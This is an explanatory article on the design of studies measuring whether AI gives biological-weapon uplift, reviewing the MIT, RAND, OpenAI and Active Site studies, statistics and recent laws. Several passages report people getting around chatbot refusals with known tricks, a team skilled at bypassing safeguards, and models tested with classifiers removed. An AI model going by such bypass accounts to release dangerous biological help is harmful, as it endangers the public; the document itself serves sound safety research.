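# Pre-registration, adversarial collaboration and blinding in studies of AI biological risk

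## What an uplift study measures and who uses the result

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer detailed questions about biology and advise on laboratory work. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that techniques that help researchers develop vaccines could also help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers, AI companies and governments have run studies of whether access to AI makes such misuse easier. Critics have said that these studies confirm what their designers already believed, whether the designers expected danger or none. The proposed remedies, mostly taken from medicine and psychology, include assigning participants to groups randomly, recording hypotheses before the data come in (pre-registration), keeping graders from knowing who had AI (blinding), and having people with opposed views design a study together (adversarial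 collaboration).

Uplift, the quantity in dispute, is the change in what people can do when they have AI, compared with people who have only a stated alternative such as the internet. An uplift study is an experiment that measures this change by comparing the two groups. The name implies an increase, but not every study finds one, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call it a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. They interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies.

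An uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the comparison group used. Paskov and colleagues found that some researchers give that group basic internet search, while others give it human experts or different software. A model may greatly help people who otherwise have only a search engine, yet add nothing for people who can consult a helpful virologist. Researchers now have to take steps to keep even an "internet only" group from using AI, because search engines show AI summaries above their links and participants can open a chatbot on their own phones.

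### Difference, risk ratio and odds ratio

Suppose 200 people with no laboratory experience attempt a task. Half may use AI and the internet, and the other half may use only the internet. Forty people in the AI group succeed, compared with 20 in the internet-only group. On a much harder task, 2 people in the AI group succeed, compared with 1 in the internet-only group.

| Measure | Calculation | Easier task (40 vs. 20 of 100) | Harder task (2 vs. 1 of 100) |
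|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Success rate with AI minus rate without | 20 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Risk ratio | Success rate with AI divided by rate without | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Odds ratio | Odds with AI divided by odds without | 2.67 | 2.02 |

Odds are successes divided by failures, so on the easier task they are 40/60 with AI and 20/80 without, which gives an odds ratio of 2.67. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare but higher when success is common, so a reader who takes 2.67 to mean "2.67 times as likely" overstates the effect. The risk ratio, however, doesn't show how rare success was. On the harder task, someone can truthfully alarm an audience by saying that AI doubled the success rate, or calm it by saying that AI helped one person in a hundred.

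To credit any of these differences to AI, researchers need to assign people to groups at random, so that talent, motivation and prior knowledge spread roughly evenly. This kind of experiment is called a randomized controlled trial (RCT). Each group is an arm, and the control arm gets the stated alternative instead of AI. The researchers should also name a primary outcome in advance, which is the one result on which the trial's main conclusion will rest. A team that tracks twenty unrelated results will more likely than not find at least one statistically significant difference by chance alone.

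Chance can also produce a gap on the primary outcome. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant when P is below 0.05. For 40 successes against 20, P is below 0.01. A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and a method for 95% intervals will capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. On the easier task, the interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.3 to 3.2. On the harder one, it runs from about 0.2 to 22, so the data fit both AI cutting the success rate by four fifths and AI multiplying it by twenty. A result like this, with no statistically significant difference, is called a null result, and it does not prove that AI has no effect.

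### Four kinds of evidence

Uplift studies are a recent and still uncommon way to judge biological risk. The most common method is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a model answers alone and a computer grades. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published safety tests of eight AI companies and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are appealing because anyone with access can rerun them on the next model and compare scores. Some are very hard, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on its questions in their own specialties.

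No human user takes part in a benchmark, so the score cannot show whether a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, or carry out a right one. Ho and Berg conclude that a model with a low score probably adds little risk, but that a high score does not settle whether a model adds risk.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might, try to get past its safeguards, and judge how dangerous its answers are. They can follow leads that people writing test questions would not have foreseen. But the method lacks a comparison. If a virologist draws on years of training to get a sound plan from a chatbot, nobody knows what a novice would have obtained, or what either would have found in a library. Paskov and colleagues note that red-teaming often lacks the controlled structure needed for a reliable causal estimate.

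Uplift studies on written tasks compare people working with AI to people working without it, but do not test laboratory work. Participants answer questions, plan procedures or write code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 biology novices worked on eight sets of problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with available expert scores, novices with AI scored higher than the experts.

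The effect is large and the interval stays far from 1, but the interval does not reflect two weaknesses in the design. Ten of the 57 participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order instead of at random, and everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have changed how hard they tried. The results also complicate the use of benchmarks, because the models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. The novices were not getting as much from the models as they could have. That gap may shrink with practice, so a study of today's users can understate how much the same model will help people who have had another year to learn it.

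In wet-lab trials, participants handle cells, DNA and liquids at a bench. For safety, they use a benign proxy, a harmless organism or task that stands in for a dangerous one. Only wet-lab trials test tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, which skeptics of AI biorisk regard as a main obstacle for amateurs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public example, a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site that found no significant difference on its primary outcome. Ho and Berg expect wet-lab trials to overstate AI's danger if the proxy is too easy or the laboratory comes fully stocked, and to understate it if the deadline is short or the volunteers lack an attacker's determination.

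To carry out an attack, somebody must intend it, obtain the materials and equipment, make the agent, and deliver it, all without getting caught. Very roughly, the expected number of attacks is the number of people who want to carry one out, multiplied by the chance of getting through each stage. An uplift study estimates how AI changes one or two of those chances. Even a small uplift matters a good deal if many people can already get through the other stages, but doubling the chance of success at one stage changes almost nothing if the chance at another is close to zero. Skeptics and those who are worried disagree about how hard the other stages are. Skeptics stress that virology laboratories are expensive to assemble and hard to acquire unnoticed. Those who are worried answer that quite a lot of people already have access to one, and that some routes may not need one at all.

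Intent is the hardest part to study because researchers cannot recruit people who want to cause a catastrophe. They recruit students or professionals instead and hope that the difference in motive does not matter much. They also have to pick one route among many. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on the routes nobody studied.

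### Developers and lawmakers

AI developers are the most immediate users of this evidence. Several have published policies under which they add protections before or during release if evaluations show that a model has reached a stated threshold of dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. The company had not shown that the model could do this, but said it could no longer clearly rule it out. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials, in which novices planned how to acquire a bioweapon, had found notable uplift and contributed to the decision. Ho and Berg thought the precaution was largely justified, even though they did not consider the existing evaluations strong evidence that AI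 enables amateurs to build bioweapons.

The arrangement creates a conflict of interest. A company that finds a danger has to pay for safeguards and perhaps delay a product, so it has a reason not to test thoroughly. Ho and Berg examined eight companies and, as of June 2025, found nothing published by four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) on whether they tested for biological risk.

Legislators have begun to require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state the extent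 to which outside evaluators took part. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines catastrophic risk to include "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The definition excludes information from a model that the public could already find, in much the same form, without a foundation model, the statute's term for a large general-purpose AI model. In effect, the legislature wrote an uplift comparison into the law, with a world without such models as the baseline. Information therefore does not count as public just because a rival chatbot would also provide it. A control arm with internet access but no AI comes close to this baseline. The match is imperfect because the exclusion concerns information, while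 an uplift study measures what people manage to do, and a model can help people do more by patiently explaining public facts.

SB 53 does not tell companies which tests to run. It also lets them redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, provided they describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full version for five years. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains the law as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers risk entrenching rules that do not work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to generate the evidence for later rules, so the quality of that evidence matters to the public.

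New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the California definition, including the exclusion for public information. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

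Beyond disclosure, the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and since August 2, 2026 the European AI Office has had the power to check them. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand access to a model, evaluate it, order the provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California may move in the same direction. On November 18, 2026, the governor's office recommended that the state itself set baseline standards and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law.

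### Why the methods matter more now

For some years developers could use benchmarks as a cheap first screen. A model that failed a virology exam was unlikely to be much use to an attacker, so there was little need for an expensive human trial to confirm it. That screen has stopped working because models now outscore experts on most biology benchmarks. By 2025 one model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, within the experts' own specialties. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, though the hardest ones still separate newer models from older ones. It also found that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers consider relevant to real risks. Benchmarks can still track progress, but developers can no longer point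 to a poor score as a reason not to worry.

The evidence has to come from human studies instead, and there are few of them. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 with the researchers running them, and six of these dealt mainly with biology. The median study had 110 participants, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16, for security or commercial reasons. These studies are also hard to rerun when a better model comes out, because each rerun means recruiting and paying new participants. Readers who doubt a benchmark score can often repeat the test in an afternoon, but they usually have to judge an uplift study by its design alone: who took part, what the control arm could use, which task stood in for the dangerous one, and when the researchers decided what would count as success.

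## How a biorisk study can confirm what it assumes

A study is self-confirming when its design, or the way people read it, lets its designers keep their prior belief whatever the results. This can happen without anyone faking data. Researchers who expect danger may pick a scenario in which an attack is possible, a task AI is good at, and a loose standard of success. If AI still does not help much, they can say that the next model will.

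Critics have usually made this charge in pieces. Put together, it consists of six claims:

- The scenario takes for granted a capable attacker with a workable plan, so the study cannot find that such attackers are rare or that the plan would fail.
- Participants do a task that suits AI, such as gathering information, and nobody measures the harder parts of making a weapon.
- The researchers decide what a result means after they have seen it.
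- The graders know, or can guess, who had AI.
- The sample is so small that a null result is likely even if AI helps, and the researchers then read the null as "not yet."
- The people who fund the studies and the people who run them share a view of the answer.

A study can have one of these six flaws without having the others. A study with all six could still reach a true conclusion, but the study would give readers no good reason to believe it.

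How much a study should change a reader's mind depends on how much more probable its result is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose that students with chatbots would find alarming information 95% of the time if AI provides uplift, and 90% of the time if it provides none, because they could find the same information with a web search. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so a reader who thought uplift 50% likely before the study should think it 51% likely afterward.

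The same arithmetic applies to reassuring results. Suppose a small trial has a 20% chance of detecting a real uplift, so it returns a null result 80% of the time if the uplift exists and about 95% of the time if it does not. After a null result, the reader who started at 50% should still put the probability of uplift at 46%.

### Acting out a threat

Long before chatbots existed, scholars in science and technology studies made a version of this charge against assessments of biological weapons. Their field examines how institutions and social habits shape technical knowledge.

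Analysts have little history from which to calculate the probability of a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. Security planners turned to scenarios instead. Cultural Anthropology's *The Generic Biothreat, or, How We Became Unprepared*, a companion page to a 2008 essay by the social scientist Andrew Lakoff, describes how experts came to rely on "imaginative enactment" of plausible disasters rather than calculating risk from the record of past disease.

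In *Unprepared*, Lakoff gives the example of Dark Winter, a June 2001 exercise that simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. Biodefense advocates developed it to help convince officials that the threat was serious. Officials who spend two days managing an imaginary epidemic come away with a vivid sense of what one would be like, but they learn nothing about whether anybody could start one, because the attack was part of the script.

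Kathleen Vogel, who studies how intelligence analysts judge biological weapons, argued more broadly in a 2013 lecture, *A New Framework for Assessing Bioweapons Threats*, that social factors in laboratories, organizations and politics had shaped American assessments since the 1990s. One of the cases was Iraq's supposed mobile bioweapons laboratories, which US officials described before the 2003 invasion but inspectors never found. In the 2008 paper *Framing biosecurity*, Vogel argued that the dominant way of discussing bioterrorism after September 11 drew attention away from other important considerations.

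The neglected consideration is often practical skill. In an article for Harvard's Belfer Center, Vogel examined a US advisory board's review of controversial bird flu experiments. The board could not assess the hands-on knowledge behind the work, which was critical to whether a terrorist group could repeat it. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, published in a CIA journal, Vogel warned that such blind spots could lead to more intelligence failures.

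In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, applies the critique to AI. She observes that since the 1980s, people have said each new biotechnology would let the unskilled make weapons. She argues that assessors start from a worst case, look at one early stage of development, and treat access to instructions as ability. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon from the institute that designed it, and still needed five years to produce the weapon.

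The history is good evidence that written instructions are not enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, because no earlier weapons program had a tool that could answer questions while the work was going wrong. Skeptics can also protect their beliefs from evidence. Vogel writes in *AI and bio-threat assessments* that the possibility of AI aiding bioweapons development "remains distant," but cites no measurement and does not say what finding would make it seem closer. When a trial shows uplift at one stage, a skeptic can point to the stages it left out, and no ethical trial can include them all. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does propose something researchers could measure, namely what working scientists can and cannot do with AI in their own experiments.

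### A classroom exercise without a control group

In 2023, non-scientist students and instructors in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future split into three groups of three or four and spent an hour finding out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) report in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* that the chatbots named four viruses, described in general terms how someone might obtain them, and answered questions about equipment and suppliers. Two groups used known tricks to get around occasional refusals. The third presented itself as worried about laboratory accidents and met no refusals.

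The paper concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified pandemic-class agents, chatbots would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

Almost all of this criticism applies to the exercise. No group worked without chatbots, and students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is hard to know what the chatbots contributed. The paper relies on each group's report of its own discoveries, with no independent graders. The students had also already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics.

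Soice and colleagues give the clearest example of keeping a belief despite the data when they explain why the chatbots fell short. They accept that chatbots could not yet walk a novice through causing a pandemic, but attribute this mainly to the limits of public knowledge about suitable viruses and less to weaknesses in the chatbots. Yet the chatbots had overlooked an essential requirement for making one of the four viruses, and a novice would have had little chance of noticing the mistake.

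Soice and colleagues acknowledged that their study was a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments. It showed that the safeguards of the time were easy to get around, but it could not show uplift because it had no control group.

Other writers nevertheless cited the MIT exercise as evidence of uplift. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) traced the biorisk citations in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper on whether developers should openly release powerful models. The citations led to company statements based on unpublished data, to speculative essays, and to the MIT exercise. 1a3orn proposed testing such evidence by asking whether people could get the same information elsewhere with only a little more trouble, and whether lack of information is what actually stops them. The exercise addressed neither question.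 Apart from Anthropic's private data, 1a3orn found nothing in the chain of citations that could have led to the conclusion that open models were safe in this respect.

A second study, apparently by the same team, followed later that year. Participants with college or graduate training in biology questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model, one with its safeguards removed. The researchers checked the conversations against a list of necessary information they had compiled themselves from online and scientific sources. Participants found several of the items but not all. Again, no group used search alone.

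The researchers answered that they meant chatbots make it easier to find what people could otherwise find with more effort. 1a3orn replied that the experiment had not tested this, and that one could have said the same of Google when it was new. The objection is sound, because researchers can measure ease by timing people with and without AI, as OpenAI did a few months later.

1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the MIT paper's authors worked, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn offered two explanations: the funder wanted to learn the truth and overlooked the missing control groups, or it wanted citations to support a policy it already favored. The grants are consistent with both, since a foundation worried about pandemics would fund people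 who share that worry in either case.

Several readers pushed back, noting that the policy paper did not propose banning existing open models and that a footnote expressly declined to call them too risky. In a forum discussion titled *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, one commenter defended using the MIT exercise, despite its flaws, as grounds for temporary regulation while researchers built better tests. Caution may well be a good policy when the stakes are high and the evidence is poor, but that argument was just as strong before the exercise took place.

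### Two studies with control arms

In January 2024 the research organization RAND published the comparison that the MIT exercise lacked. Mouton and colleagues organized researchers into 12 "red cells" of three people and had each cell play attackers in one of four scenarios. They randomly assigned one cell in each scenario to use only the internet and the other two to use the internet plus one of two unnamed language models. Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan.

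Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. When the two scores differ, the geometric mean is lower than an ordinary average. One cell scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37, while an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

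Plans made with AI scored an average of 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans made without it. The 0.22-point difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.64). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the individual scores, runs from about 1.25 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better.

This result counts against the simplest form of the charge, that a study's design choices guarantee an alarming finding. RAND's scenarios assumed determined attackers, and the task consisted of research and writing, which language models do relatively well, yet the study did not produce an alarming finding.

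The assumed scenario still affected the data. One internet-only cell spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. It received the lowest viability score of the four internet-only cells, and Mouton and colleagues suggest that this objection may be related to its weak performance. Excluding that scenario would widen AI's apparent disadvantage from 0.22 to nearly 0.6 points. The scoring scale had no way to credit a team for concluding that the attack would not work.

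Who was on a team also mattered more than whether it had AI. RAND ran three extra cells on one scenario, all with AI. Two cells without much experience of biology or language models scored 1.25 and 2.12. A cell of people skilled at getting around chatbot safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 cells. RAND added that cell during the study, after seeing others struggle with refusals. Only four experts scored its plan, and they did not hold the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues credited the cell's success on the biology to diligent reading of scientific papers rather than to the model.

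With so much variation between teams, 12 cells were too few to detect a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that unsuitable participants or limits of the design could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous. They still concluded that attack planning was beyond the models' "existing capability frontier," but said they had not measured how far beyond.

A phrase like "existing frontier" can lead readers to infer that an effect has not appeared yet but will. That inference held up for written tasks. In the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with newer models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But a prediction that an effect will appear can never be proven wrong if it has no date. To make it testable, researchers would have to specify the models, the task and the size of the effect they expect.

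Later the same month, OpenAI published a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI compared participants with and without GPT-4 on accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and self-rated difficulty.

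With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 among experts and 0.25 among students. Completeness rose by 0.82 among experts and 0.41 among students. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant, and that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift." OpenAI also found no evidence that the model saved people time.

### The dispute over the correction

The "not statistically significant" result depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual cutoff of 0.05 by the number of tests, which guards against chance findings but makes real effects harder to detect. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 combinations, so correcting for all of them would lower the cutoff to 0.001. OpenAI said in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, without the correction, the difference would have been significant.

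Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this footnote contradicted the reassuring headline. He wrote that the correction suits a search through many unrelated outcomes, but this study tested one obvious hypothesis, that a language model makes people more accurate. He concluded that OpenAI had underreported the risk, probably by accident, and called for a follow-up with more experts and a single pre-registered test.

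Marcus was right that the correction was severe, especially since the same people produced all the scores and the tests therefore overlapped. But accuracy looks like the obvious measure partly because it went up. OpenAI reported five measures without naming one as primary, and no dated record existed to settle which was the main one. If innovation had risen while accuracy stayed flat, a worried reader could have called innovation the obvious measure, since a model that invents new methods would be more frightening than one that summarizes old ones.

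Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 were more likely to reach a high score on each of the five tasks, which Marcus compared to five coin flips all coming up heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 25 people did all five tasks, so the results were not independent, and a slightly stronger group would tend to come out ahead every time. Marcus also pointed to a fourfold increase on one task, where four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, compared with one of 25 without it. Given five successes among 50 people, chance alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 arm about 17% of the time.

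OpenAI used a score of 8 out of 10 as a threshold for concern. It also tried other cutoffs, and said it was not yet clear what level of increased access to information would be dangerous. People would therefore still have argued about what a significant result meant.

OpenAI's study did better on grading, because the expert graders did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4. They may still have been able to guess, since those answers tended to be longer and more detailed. OpenAI was unsure whether the higher completeness scores meant that participants had found more information or only written more down.

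### How to design a reassuring study

Someone who wanted a comforting answer could test a weak or heavily guarded model, recruit few participants, give them a short task, and report no significant difference. The RAND and OpenAI studies had some of these features, though there is no sign that their designers wanted that result.

One of RAND's two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. RAND's null result therefore partly reflected that model's safeguards in the summer of 2023. OpenAI gave its experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, but gave students the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The experts gained more from AI, but nobody can tell how much of the difference came from their training and how much from the less restricted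 model.

OpenAI also turned off the model's browsing and data analysis tools and limited sessions to five hours, though the time limit probably mattered little, since 98 of the 100 participants finished. The scoring rule may have had a larger effect. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who missed an early step received no credit for later ones, and so could score the same as someone who had found nothing correct. If GPT-4 helped mainly with later steps, some of that help would not have shown up in the scores. OpenAI also acknowledged that, with 25 people in each arm of each group, it could detect only very large effects.

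Public accounts of the results were more reassuring than the data. Walsh quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, although the study tested only the planning of an attack. According to Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI was under pressure from policymakers and wanted to "ease our concerns."

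*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) also moves from "no significant difference" to "no meaningful risk." It reviews four early studies: the MIT exercise, RAND's, OpenAI's, and a trial by Anthropic that reported "minor uplift" without full statistics. It concludes that access to information through current models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet, which small null studies cannot establish. The review is more convincing when it says that these studies covered only access to information, and that researchers should analyze the whole chain from intention to release.

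Peppin and colleagues also noticed that one biosecurity consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in all of these studies except the MIT exercise. This could carry the same blind spots from one study to the next. But if a shared belief in the danger decided the outcome, one would expect all the studies Gryphon joined to produce alarming results, and some did not. Some of the people who wrote the review have an interest in finding little danger, because they work for Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models and would benefit if regulators worried less about them.

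Changing who funds a study does not fully solve this problem. Ho and Berg suggest that readers may reasonably trust outside evaluators more than they trust AI companies testing their own products. But Walsh points out that nonprofits and universities may not get access to unreleased or modified models, such as the one OpenAI gave its experts. The evaluators with the least stake in the result may therefore have to test a weaker model.

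The cutoff for statistical significance is also not neutral, because a stricter cutoff makes a reassuring result more likely. OpenAI noted that standard statistical methods mostly guard against false alarms, while missing a catastrophic risk may do far more harm than a false alarm.

### The case for assuming an attacker

Researchers have a good reply to the complaint about scenarios. An uplift study estimates how AI changes the chance of success for someone who is already trying, so it has to assume an attempt. Similarly, engineers crash a car into a wall to learn what would happen to the passengers, without claiming that drivers often hit walls.

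Mouton and colleagues defend their scenarios by arguing that nobody can list every possible attack. Instead of looking for the single most likely one, they varied the attackers, from a doomsday cult to a private military company, to reduce the chance of being badly wrong. Their RAND study assumed an attack, as Dark Winter did, but it also had a comparison group, which Dark Winter lacked. Its result could therefore be that AI made no difference.

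The reply holds only as long as people remember that the finding is conditional. An estimate of how much AI helps a determined attacker doesn't measure how many such attackers exist. Details of the scenario, such as a stocked laboratory or a short deadline, can also determine the result without readers noticing. Researchers have to choose these details, but they can involve people who doubt the scenario in choosing them.

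The other weaknesses have remedies of their own, most of which other fields have used for decades.

| Weakness | Proposed remedy | What the remedy is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario assumes a capable attacker and a workable plan | Skeptics and worried researchers choose the scenario together | Either side can object to an assumption that would decide the result |
| The task suits AI | Randomized wet-lab trials with harmless organisms | Participants have to do the work as well as describe it |
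| Researchers settle the meaning afterward | Pre-registration, and a danger threshold fixed in advance | Nobody can pick the outcome, the analysis or the cutoff to fit the data |
| Graders know or guess the arm | Blinding, including removal of clues such as length and style | Expectations have less influence on scores |
| A small study finds nothing, and people read the null as "not yet" | Larger samples, with the smallest detectable effect stated beforehand | A null can rule out effects large enough to matter |
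| Funders and researchers share a view | Adversarial collaboration | People who expect opposite results agree beforehand on what each would show |

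## Randomized laboratory trials with harmless organisms

Written tests measure whether people can get good instructions. Skeptics such as Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley think most amateurs would fail when they tried to follow those instructions. No score on a planning exercise can prove the skeptics wrong, but a laboratory trial could, because participants have to hand in something physical, such as living cells or a finished piece of DNA, that an instrument can check against a standard.

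A trial also tests the opposite belief. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. If they are right, a fair number of beginners should learn those skills in a couple of months, whereas skeptics would expect most to fail with or without AI. The control arm tests this by itself, without a comparison to the group using AI.

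### Choosing a harmless stand-in

Researchers cannot let beginners practice on a dangerous pathogen, so they need a harmless proxy. Based on a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a good proxy should be, in order of importance, safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective.

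A task is safe if no likely mistake can create a hazard. A task fails this test if its ingredients are harmless separately but dangerous when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing them.

A resolving task is one that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, which leaves AI room to help. The pilot's task was too easy. Ten laboratory employees with no bench experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a routine procedure that takes about three days. Five, chosen at random, could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the internet-only group finished within two attempts, so even if everyone with AI had finished, the risk ratio would have been only 1.67. A task can also be too hard, because if hardly anyone in either arm finishes, there are too few successes to compare.

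A representative task requires the skills that a particular kind of attacker would need and uses equipment that this attacker would plausibly have. Equipment matters more than one might expect. When the Los Alamos team first tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, it often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button.

In a segmented task, people who fail at one stage can still attempt the next, so researchers learn which stages AI helps with. The outcome of an objective task doesn't depend much on an observer's judgment.

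These properties conflict. An attacker who fails at the first stage has nothing to take to the second, so segmenting a task makes it less representative. Romero-Severson and colleagues also doubt that anyone can find a task that is both resolving and representative without trying many candidates on many volunteers. They suggest taking a representative task and making it harder with short deadlines, missing supplies or mislabeled samples, and they recommend obstacles that people without AI would find hard to diagnose. This advice is risky for a field accused of confirming its own beliefs, because a team that chooses obstacles for that reason partly determines its result.

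Nobody can check a proxy directly, because that would mean giving the same beginners the dangerous task. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested instead asking domain experts and the officials who will use the result, before the trial, how good they think the proxy is and what each possible result would imply.

If the proxy is easier than the dangerous task, failure is more informative than success, because beginners who cannot make a simple, harmless virus are unlikely to make a harder one. But this reasoning applies to how many people succeed, not to how much AI helps them. AI might help more on a harder task, where there are more problems to solve, or less, if a chatbot cannot observe those problems.

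### The Active Site trial

The research nonprofit Active Site ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About half studied biology-related subjects, so "novice" here means someone new to lab work but not necessarily to biology. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

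All participants first took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI arm and 76 to the internet-only arm. The assignment program used public random numbers from a US government service, drawn at times fixed in advance. This prevented anyone on the team from steering promising students into one arm. The team registered its primary outcome beforehand, and the scientists who tested the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

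The internet-only group could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. They could read discussion forums but not post on them. The AI group had all of this plus the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Removing the classifiers makes the trial more informative than RAND's 2023 study, in which some participants went back to ordinary searching because of refusals.

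Participants received goals instead of protocols. They had to find a method, learn what the equipment did and choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They worked alone, without technical help from staff, and could try each task as often as they liked.

The trial began with a pipetting exercise, followed by three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and getting cells to produce a virus. A fifth task was to measure an amount of RNA. The core tasks model the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the primary outcome was success at all three. The trial used adeno-associated virus, which cannot replicate by itself, as a proxy. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a public summary of the trial, notes that scientists generally consider this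 virus simpler to build than influenza.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a risk ratio of 0.79. With so few completions, this ratio depends heavily on luck. It would have been 1.23 if one more person had finished with AI and one fewer without.

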